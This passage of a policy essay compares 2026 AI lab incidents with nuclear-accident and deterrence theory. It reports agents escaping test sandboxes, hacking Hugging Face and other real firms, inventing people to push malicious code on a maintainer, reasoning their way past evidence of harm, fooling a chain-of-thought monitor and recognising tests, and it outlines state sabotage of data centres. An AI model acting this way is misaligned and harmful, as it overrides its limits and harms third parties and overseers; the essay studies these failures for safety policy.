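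### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show their full abilities. Its technical report attributes much of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

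Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later added a fourth, which had happened in January. In each case the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, its Mythos 5 model published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the model's fictional target.

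The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and turning off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

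AISI and Anthropic both published studies of this incident on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to replay the worst run from just before the attack. They edited the model's notes to add increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued in every replay, although when asked separately it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

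Järviniemi and his co-authors call this "motivated reasoning", because the model's invalid arguments always favoured carrying on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what the behaviour shows about the model's alignment. The company's first response had focused on testing. In August, it had said that a broader conversation was needed about how to evaluate such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

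People disagree about whether these events count as loss of control. Booth reports that observers see the Hugging Face attack as the first real case. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the agent had not gone rogue, because it did what it was asked to do, though by cheating. The agents acted against their developers' intentions, but people could still stop them. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert.

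### Interactive complexity

OpenAI's incident closely fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity. OpenAI's agents shared an internal store of software, and in May they began using it to communicate with one another, which the company had not expected. In early July agents compromised the store and caused an outage. Later that month they got out of the test environment through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the store. Perrow had warned about components like this, which serve several others. At AISI, runs that should have been independent also became connected when one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website and later agents found and used them.

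The models themselves are also hard to understand. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. It searched its training data but didn't find a single root cause.

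But engineers can investigate a model in ways that were impossible with a crashed bomber. They can restart it from any point in a recorded run, change one piece of evidence and see what it does next. They can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, although this is an incomplete record of how it reaches a decision.

Anthropic also believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That makes them more like Bhopal, which Perrow attributed to avoidable mistakes, than like Three Mile Island. OpenAI's incident is a better candidate for a normal accident, because the company did isolate its environment, but several unexpected events inside it combined to break the isolation.

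### Tight coupling

The failures of 2026 took hours or days, even though agents act quickly and need no rest. Anthropic's runs each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and AISI's problem lasted from 25 to 28 July. There was plenty of time to intervene, but nobody was watching closely enough to do so. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring that detected unusual traffic, and Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August. By Perrow's standard these tests were loosely coupled, so live monitoring could help a great deal.

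Coupling is tighter when an agent runs a system that cannot safely stop. Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

Fast releases also remove slack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting its agents work more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, appeared only after this review, in monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks were hard to test in 24 hours.

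METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a possible late warning of another kind in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR thinks Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of AI systems automating AI research, though it agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

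Even so, a company can postpone a release by a month and lose only money and its competitive position, whereas officers who received a false warning of a missile attack had only minutes to decide how to respond. Much of the tight coupling in AI development is a choice that companies could reverse if their rivals did the same.

### AI systems that watch similar AI systems

Back-ups protect a system best when they fail independently, but AI companies often use one model to check another from the same family. Anthropic used Claude to search for incidents that Claude had caused. The company's first search, which also relied on an AI agent, missed the set of transcripts that contained the January incident.

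Anthropic later tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had wrongly concluded that its environment was simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. The same error would have defeated both the model's restraint and the check on it, much as one overheated motor in Colorado once cut several supposedly independent warning lines.

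The safeguards that worked at AISI were of different kinds. A network alarm went off, a maintainer rejected suspicious code, and a member of the public opened a file in a sealed environment in case it was malicious. AISI thought the margin of safety was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance. OpenAI concludes in its report, as Sagan does, that security controls must be independent of one another.

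Many of the failures also happened after testers turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The results therefore may not apply directly to products with safeguards. The tests themselves are also a concern, because the most capable models may have the fewest safeguards during testing.

### Revenue, release dates and safety

AI companies earn money from agents that finish difficult tasks, so persistence is part of what they sell, but it can also lead an agent to exceed the limits of its task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favour models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish. Their evidence is indirect, and Anthropic found some evidence against the idea. Biased reasoning appeared in its training runs but did not become more common as training went on.

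Commercial secrecy can limit outside checks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. The redactions would protect its business and might also slow a dangerous race, and an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more. Nuclear states faced a similar difficulty. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's finding that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

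Anthropic has also accepted criticism it could have suppressed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Anthropic's response to the summer's accidents is harder to judge. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment. Withholding a model from a test prevents an accident during that test, but it also removes an independent check before release.

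AISI has no product to sell, yet it had the same kind of accident. It wanted realistic tests, and had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Safety can therefore conflict with an organisation's other goals even without a profit motive.

### Have they learned?

In the summer of 2026, there were several failures to learn from earlier incidents. OpenAI's agents misused the same software store in May and early July, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed that attack on 21 July. Four days later, AISI's agents, which still had open internet access, began attacking real targets. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents at Meta and Google, and two more at OpenAI, which it disclosed in September. Some of these may have happened before anyone could have learned from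 the July disclosures.

All three organisations then changed their procedures or announced changes. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. AISI (2026) also accepts that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Anthropic has introduced more thorough monitoring, rules for outside testers and new tests before release, including one modelled on its own configuration mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out work on security, monitoring and alignment, and OpenAI's technical report adds a plan to centralise incident response. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls will be enough to prevent similar incidents.

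It is less clear whether the models have improved. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight of them through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 per cent. The rate rose across OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was tested before its public release, with its cyber filters off.

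These trends are hard to interpret because the models often recognised they were being tested. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected the test was about their alignment, so their lower rates may not carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its higher rate may not carry over either. In Anthropic's replication of its Mythos 5 incident, the rate of severely harmful action fell from about 80 per cent to about 30 per cent in Mythos 5.1, a much smaller improvement than in AISI's test.

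The incidents have also prompted outside investigations. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the OpenAI case. METR has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for at least eight weeks, during which employees may share confidential information. These groups need the companies' consent, whereas government investigators can compel answers. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

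Sagan found that military organisations learned little from accidents, partly because they hid them or blamed junior staff. The AI organisations have done better on both counts. They published long accounts within weeks or months, and Anthropic publicly withdrew its first explanation. Their new procedures are also more extensive than SAC's response to the Thule crash, after which SAC still planned to fly armed bombers over the base in a crisis. But it is too early to judge, because the AI companies' new rules are only a few months old, and SAC's planning shows that an organisation may follow a new rule in quiet times and abandon it under pressure.

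### Which incidents companies must report

Laws now require developers to report some AI incidents, mostly those that seriously harmed someone. The EU's AI Act imposes this duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

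| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| California | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
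| New York | Incidents similar to those in California | 72 hours |

The incidents of 2026 show how much these rules can miss. Nobody died or was injured, so most of California's categories do not apply. Its category for deception requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk, and excludes tests designed to provoke the behaviour. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests. The public knows about most of these incidents because the organisations chose to disclose them.

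Calculating an incident rate requires a count of incidents and a count of the occasions on which one could have happened. No usable count of either exists for AI. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic found seven such runs in a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. Neither figure measures the risk from a typical agent at work, because AISI set an unusually hard task with safeguards off, and most of Anthropic's transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone.

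NORAD could count its 3,703 routine conferences over 18 months because its officers handled them all under the same procedure. AI developers have no agreed definition of a near miss and no common unit of exposure, such as hours of work by agents with internet access. Some also search for incidents more thoroughly than others, so a company that reports more may simply have looked harder. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but only of incidents that meet the state's definition.

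### Are new developers more dangerous than old ones?

Sagan gave five reasons to expect more accidents in new nuclear states. The first, a lack of money and skill for safety, applies fairly well to AI. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published experts' grades of eight companies' safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba received a D or D−. The grades depend partly on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company would score badly.

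Direct tests also showed a gap. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. The center has an interest in American leadership in AI, but bias alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. A lack of money is not the only cause, since Meta is wealthy and still received a D.

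Sagan also worried about secrecy, because outsiders cannot check a hidden weapons programme. Some followers disclose less than the leaders. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading companies usually publish, and added one the following month. But the leading companies' secrets matter more. Unreleased research models were involved in the attack on Hugging Face and in one of Anthropic's incidents, and the public had no way to know what those models could do.

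His other reasons do not separate new developers from old ones. Nuclear neighbours have only minutes to check a warning, but AI developers have no similar warning to check. Nervous political leaders might let local commanders decide when to fire. AI companies also let agents act without approval, but they do it to save time, and the leading companies do it at least as much as the followers. Domestic unrest loosely resembles turmoil inside a company, such as the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back, but OpenAI was a leading company and no accident followed.

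The comparison also leaves out capability. A crude bomb may be more likely to explode by accident than a sophisticated one, whereas a weak model can do little damage even if its developer is careless. Järviniemi and colleagues think rising capability may partly explain why OpenAI's newer models attacked more often. The leading developers therefore encounter new kinds of failure first, and developers that reach the same level later can copy their precautions if they want to. A new developer some way behind the frontier probably adds less risk than Sagan's argument suggests, but one that catches up without investing in safety could add more than any of the leaders.

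### Testing, patching and withdrawing models

AI companies also have ways to prevent accidents that were not available to militaries. SAC could not rehearse a nuclear crisis thousands of times to see how often its officers would make a mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues ran about 3,300 simulated challenges on eight models without putting anyone at risk. If a company finds a fault in a model that runs on its own computers, it can retrain the model, add a filter, or withdraw the model from every customer at once.

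The companies also tell the public more than militaries did. Anthropic released the full transcript of its most serious Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it. In an earlier risk assessment, it described the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and SAC would probably not have published a similar statement about its bombers in 1962.

These advantages make accidents easier to correct once someone has noticed them, but help less with predicting them. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as in its Mythos 5 incident, because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Tests are also less informative when a model can recognise them. Some failures happen outside tests altogether. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes an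 autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code.

The nuclear power industry found a way to share this kind of learning. After Three Mile Island, American utilities realised that an accident at any plant could ruin them all, and in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that AI companies are in the same position and could learn from that industry's self-regulation. Such openness would be a bigger change for them, since even the members of the Frontier Model Forum keep their unreleased models from one another.

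## Can fear of catastrophe restrain AI developers as it restrains nuclear states?

Waltz's argument depends on leaders who can see that an attack would bring destruction on their own country. Fear can restrain them only if the danger is visible, follows from an act they know to be dangerous, and would fall on them, and if they would be reasonably secure without acting. A nuclear attack on a state with a second-strike force meets all four conditions. The attacker knows what warheads do to cities, expects a launch to provoke retaliation, would suffer that retaliation, and keeps its own deterrent if it does not attack.

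### Testing the conditions on AI

The danger from AI is much harder to see than the danger from nuclear weapons. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed every government what a nuclear weapon could do, whereas no AI system has yet escaped human control for good. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, only 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Nobody can calculate the risk from a superintelligence the way physicists calculated some of the risks of the atomic bomb. Before the first atomic test in 1945, they worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of at most three in a million, and calculations suggested that the real risk was lower.

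The dangerous act is also hard to identify in AI development. A president knows which order starts a nuclear war, but a developer might pass the point of no return while training a model, using it inside the company or letting it design its successor, and might not notice for some time. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January 2026 incident.

The third condition holds best for an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, because it would kill the developers too. Most of the harm from a smaller catastrophe, such as an attack on a power grid, would fall on other people.

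The fourth condition fails most clearly. A nuclear state that decides not to attack still has its deterrent, but a developer that decides to wait has no protection against a rival's unsafe system and may lose customers and investors.

### Accidents and confident developers

A threat of retaliation can't prevent a loss of control over an AI, just as it can't prevent a fault in a launch circuit, because nobody chooses either. It may still discourage choices that make a loss of control more likely, such as cutting short a safety test. But AI developers have no enemy waiting to retaliate, so their fear has to come from the catastrophe itself and depends on how likely they think it is.

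Fear of catastrophe does not restrain a developer that sincerely believes its system is safe. Suppose a developer would gain 1 from a working system and lose 100 in a catastrophe. If the real chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 5, and the developer should stop. But if the developer believes the chance is 0.1 per cent, it expects to lose only 0.1 and goes ahead.

The chance that at least one developer will make this mistake rises with the number of developers. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent with two developers and 65 per cent with ten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse, because when anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person's judgement determines what happens to everybody.

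### Would developers take care to save themselves?

A common answer to these worries is that the heads of AI companies don't want to die either. The owner of a polluting factory can live upwind of it, but nobody could move away from a misaligned superintelligence. On this view, the worse the possible catastrophe, the more careful developers will be.

There is some evidence, and some theoretical support, for the idea that fear of catastrophe can restrain AI developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. In a 2025 study for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled two sides choosing whether to race. They found that if the risk of misalignment outweighs the advantage of being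 first, mutual restraint is stable, because neither side gains by breaking it.

Developers can also reduce the danger. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends heavily on how carefully people train, inspect and test their models. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

The self-preservation argument makes a convincing case that developers want to avoid catastrophe. But a developer's survival depends on the total risk, and its own caution reduces only part of that. If a rival is likely to cause a catastrophe anyway, the developer gains much less from being careful.

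### A catastrophe that everyone shares

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan (2025) models this problem with two sides that could each deploy AGI first. *V* is the value of the prize, π is the chance that the system works as intended, *D* is the loss each side suffers in a catastrophe, and *I* is the cost of deploying. In the simplest case, the winner takes the whole prize.

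A side that moves first can expect π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. If its rival moves first instead, it can expect −(1 − π)*D*, because the catastrophe would hit it just as hard. Subtracting the second payoff from the first cancels the catastrophe term and leaves π*V* − *I*. Moving first is therefore better than being overtaken whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large *D* is.

Yet deploying is worthwhile in itself only if *V* is more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, because a side whose *V* falls within it will deploy even though it expects to lose. The table gives an example in which the prize is worth 10, deploying costs 1 and the system has an 80 per cent chance of working.

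| Expected result for one side | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It moves first | −13 | −193 |
| Its rival moves first | −20 | −200 |
| Advantage of moving first | 7 | 7 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change the advantage of moving first, and it raises the upper threshold from about 26 to about 251, so the suicide region grows. But in Tan's version of a nuclear standoff, a side that waits survives and gets a payoff of 0. It attacks only if attacking is worthwhile in itself, which becomes less likely as war becomes more harmful.

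### What the model assumes

Tan's result depends most on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. The last row of the table is the best outcome for both sides, but Tan leaves it out of the comparison because the model assumes the race is already under way. The nuclear version assumes the opposite about the rival, so that a side that waits is safe. Part of the contrast between AI and nuclear weapons therefore comes from what Tan assumes the rival will do.

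Waiting can become the better choice if the rival might hold back too. In the example, it is better if the chance of that is above 35 per cent. If the loss from catastrophe were 1,000, the threshold would be 3.5 per cent. So a worse catastrophe makes restraint more attractive, provided restraint has some chance of working.

The chance that every rival holds back falls as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each rival independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100. A developer with one rival should wait, but with nine rivals the chance that they all hold back is only 13 per cent, so the developer does better by moving first. Tan's formal model has only two sides, though Tan expects the catastrophe to cancel out in the same way with more.

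*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that no rival is certain to race. A country that races persuades others that they must too, while one that holds back makes others less likely to race. The paper does not address what a country should do if its rival would race regardless. The argument is more convincing for two governments that can watch and talk to each other than for a dozen companies, since one company's restraint may have little effect on the others.

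In the basic version of the model, Tan also assumes that a catastrophe is equally likely whoever deploys first. If a developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the size of the catastrophe matters again, and a larger one gives the developer more reason to hurry. With an 80 per cent chance of success for its own system and 70 per cent for the rival's, the advantage of moving first rises from 7 to 17 when the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and to 107 when the loss is 1,000. Tan writes that Amodei, Altman and Musk have all justified their companies' haste in roughly this way. The same formula implies that a developer who thought its rival was safer might let the rival win, but developers seldom say that a rival is safer.

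Both sides in the comparison have also had the same time for safety research. If holding back delays the first deployment, the system should be safer, which is another reason to wait. If the two sides would share the prize equally, neither gains by deploying first.

Tan's two remedies are to share the prize and to make each developer post a large bond, which it would lose if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The loss would fall on that developer alone, so it would not cancel out. The bond would have to be twice *D* to remove the suicide region completely, and Tan admits that nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe. A smaller bond would still help, especially against disasters that people could survive.

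Tan also predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself, and could speed it up if each side thought its own system was safer. This is too pessimistic about disasters that show systems are less likely to work than developers believed. Such a disaster would reduce the expected prize, making it less attractive to move first even in Tan's model.

### What developers did in 2026

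A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints it and reports 1,224 signatures. Anthropic had the most signatories, about a tenth of its staff, compared with about 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google's AI lab. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

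The letter warns that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The letter is good evidence that many people who build these systems, including some in charge, are afraid of what the systems could do. That supports the self-preservation argument. But the signatories did not promise to slow their own work. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is close to what Tan's model predicts. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the letter for understating the danger.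 He said authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed about whether its chance of disaster was 2 to 20 per cent or over 90 per cent.

In September, Amodei went further and called on companies to slow down. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that other major developers backed him but policymakers were divided. In November he proposed a law that would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also let the government block risky training. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, writes that Anthropic already has a 14-day version of the wait internally. If the two waits are comparable, Anthropic accepts alone about a fifth of the delay it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges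 Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the response to his proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition led by the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The coalition says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

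The critics argue that a company which really feared its own technology would not race to build it. But Anthropic may be afraid and still think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. Amodei writes that with many actors able to build powerful AI, *how* they build it matters enormously. A frightened company in Tan's suicide region would behave much like an insincere one, so racing alone cannot show which Anthropic is. The signatures are also mixed evidence, because they include those of Soares, who wants far more caution, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development.

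A company's support for regulation doesn't reliably show that it is sincere, because rules can burden its competitors more. Sacrifices it makes when its rivals don't are better evidence. OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's 14-day wait are examples, so fear does restrain developers somewhat. But neither sacrifice comes close to giving up the race, and dropping the promise to pause was a move away from restraint.

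### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Under MAIM, the mutual threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, states (above all the United States and China) would deter each other from any AI project that could bring a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. This deterrence does not rely on developers fearing their own systems. The most dangerous project would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A rival would be in danger whether that project succeeded or escaped control, so it would have a reason to stop the project early.

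Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps. A state first spies on the project through the project staff's devices and messages. It may then secretly sabotage the work, for example by spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often. If that does not work, it can openly attack data centres or their power plants, first through computer networks and then with weapons. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks on data centres would probably be unnecessary.

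MAIM's threat of sabotage corrects two weaknesses of relying on fear of AI itself. The punishment follows from a forbidden project and falls on the state that runs it, even if that state is certain its system is safe. But the sabotage would come before the project was finished, so MAIM resembles the preventive strikes on the Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programmes more than retaliation for a nuclear attack. MAIM therefore requires both sides to be ready to make the kind of preventive strikes that they must refrain from for nuclear deterrence to be stable.

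### Objections to MAIM

A state must first find the project. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some officials in Washington doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Rehman expects no comparable signal from the first superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think ordinary espionage would reveal a great deal, since a flaw in the software of an iPhone or an office messaging service could be enough to spy on most companies. They add that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Spies and inspectors should be able to find a very large data centre, but they would find it harder to tell what its computers are doing.

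Both sides also have to know what is forbidden. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully automated AI research from research in which AI only assists, and want states to agree which projects are acceptable. But Axios reports that by June 2026 Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code. If the human share of the work keeps shrinking gradually, rivals will have no obvious point at which to act. An agreed limit on something inspectors could measure, such as the computing power used for automated research, would be clearer, though better methods could make even a small amount dangerous.

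Dispersed computing would weaken the threat further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and chips, and methods for training one model across many sites, will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They conclude that MAIM could delay dangerous AI but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree, since they do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will give states time to arrange inspections, perhaps using AI systems that can check a site without revealing its secrets. They are less worried that states will hide their projects underground, because building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

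The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. If frontier projects become very hard to hack, missiles will be the only threat left, and a state might fire them at a data centre after misjudging what was happening inside. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, though they think either might take that risk if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. The threat may therefore be hard to believe until a crisis has begun, even though sabotage would be safest early on.

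To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states improve their cyberattacks so that they need not use missiles, build data centres far from cities, and make the steps of escalation clear to each other. States could also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. These measures would help if both sides already accepted MAIM. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers on each side believe that the other side is prepared to carry out sabotage, and there may always be someone who fails to realise this.

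### A few states or many companies?

MAIM suits a few powerful states because they have intelligence agencies, cyber forces and missiles. A company that sabotaged a competitor would be committing a crime. If the competing companies are in the same country, their government does not need to sabotage them because it can inspect them and order them to stop.

Companies also make deterrence between states less reliable. Rehman observes that Cold War deterrence developed among governments that tightly controlled their arsenals and could count each other's. A government may not know what its AI companies have built, and a company might spy on a foreign rival without permission. It is unclear whether a foreign attack on a private data centre would count as an attack on the country, unless the government has said so in advance.

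Each additional company in a country could start a forbidden project without the government's approval, and the whole country might suffer the response. The government would have to control its companies before it could credibly promise restraint to a rival. If more states were involved, each would have more rivals to watch, and the victim of secret sabotage would have more suspects. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep advanced AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states, because they think MAIM, like nuclear deterrence, works only among rational actors.

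## Where does the comparison break down?

Some critics think that borrowing from nuclear strategy to think about AI, as *Superintelligence Strategy* does, misleads more than it helps. Gibbons argues that the nuclear analogy has won out over at least fifty others for AI and is misdirecting American policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. A few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks that examining this language critically reveals the real security risks of frontier AI, and that the US government needs time to deal with them.

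Christopher LaRoche, a nuclear policy fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, is a milder critic. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), he and the host discuss what eight decades of nuclear governance can and cannot teach about AI. They argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. They still find some use for the comparison because the same was true of nuclear weapons.

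In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects that people who invoke the nuclear arms race know it ended without disaster, and so reach a reassuring conclusion without having to defend it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites only the years without nuclear war, but not of Sagan, who thinks a good record can hide a great deal of danger.

Defenders reply that an analogy can teach through its differences, which is also the main finding of Hatz's review. Others think parts of the nuclear experience are still worth copying. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* argues that the norms, institutions and verification tools of the atomic age must be adapted for AI, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) also looks for lessons in that experience.

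Most of the critics object to copying nuclear policies, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the inspectors who enforce it. Their objections leave open whether Waltz's and Sagan's reasons apply to AI developers. Six differences affect the answer, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

### Could people recover from one failure?

Waltz was relaxed about new nuclear states because he thought they could do only limited harm. If weak states used their weapons, he wrote, "the world will not end", and the superpowers would probably stay out of it. If one side in a civil war fired a nuclear warhead at the other, he thought the result would be a national tragedy, not an international one. He accepted a small risk of regional disaster in return for fewer large wars, which makes sense only if the disasters stay regional.

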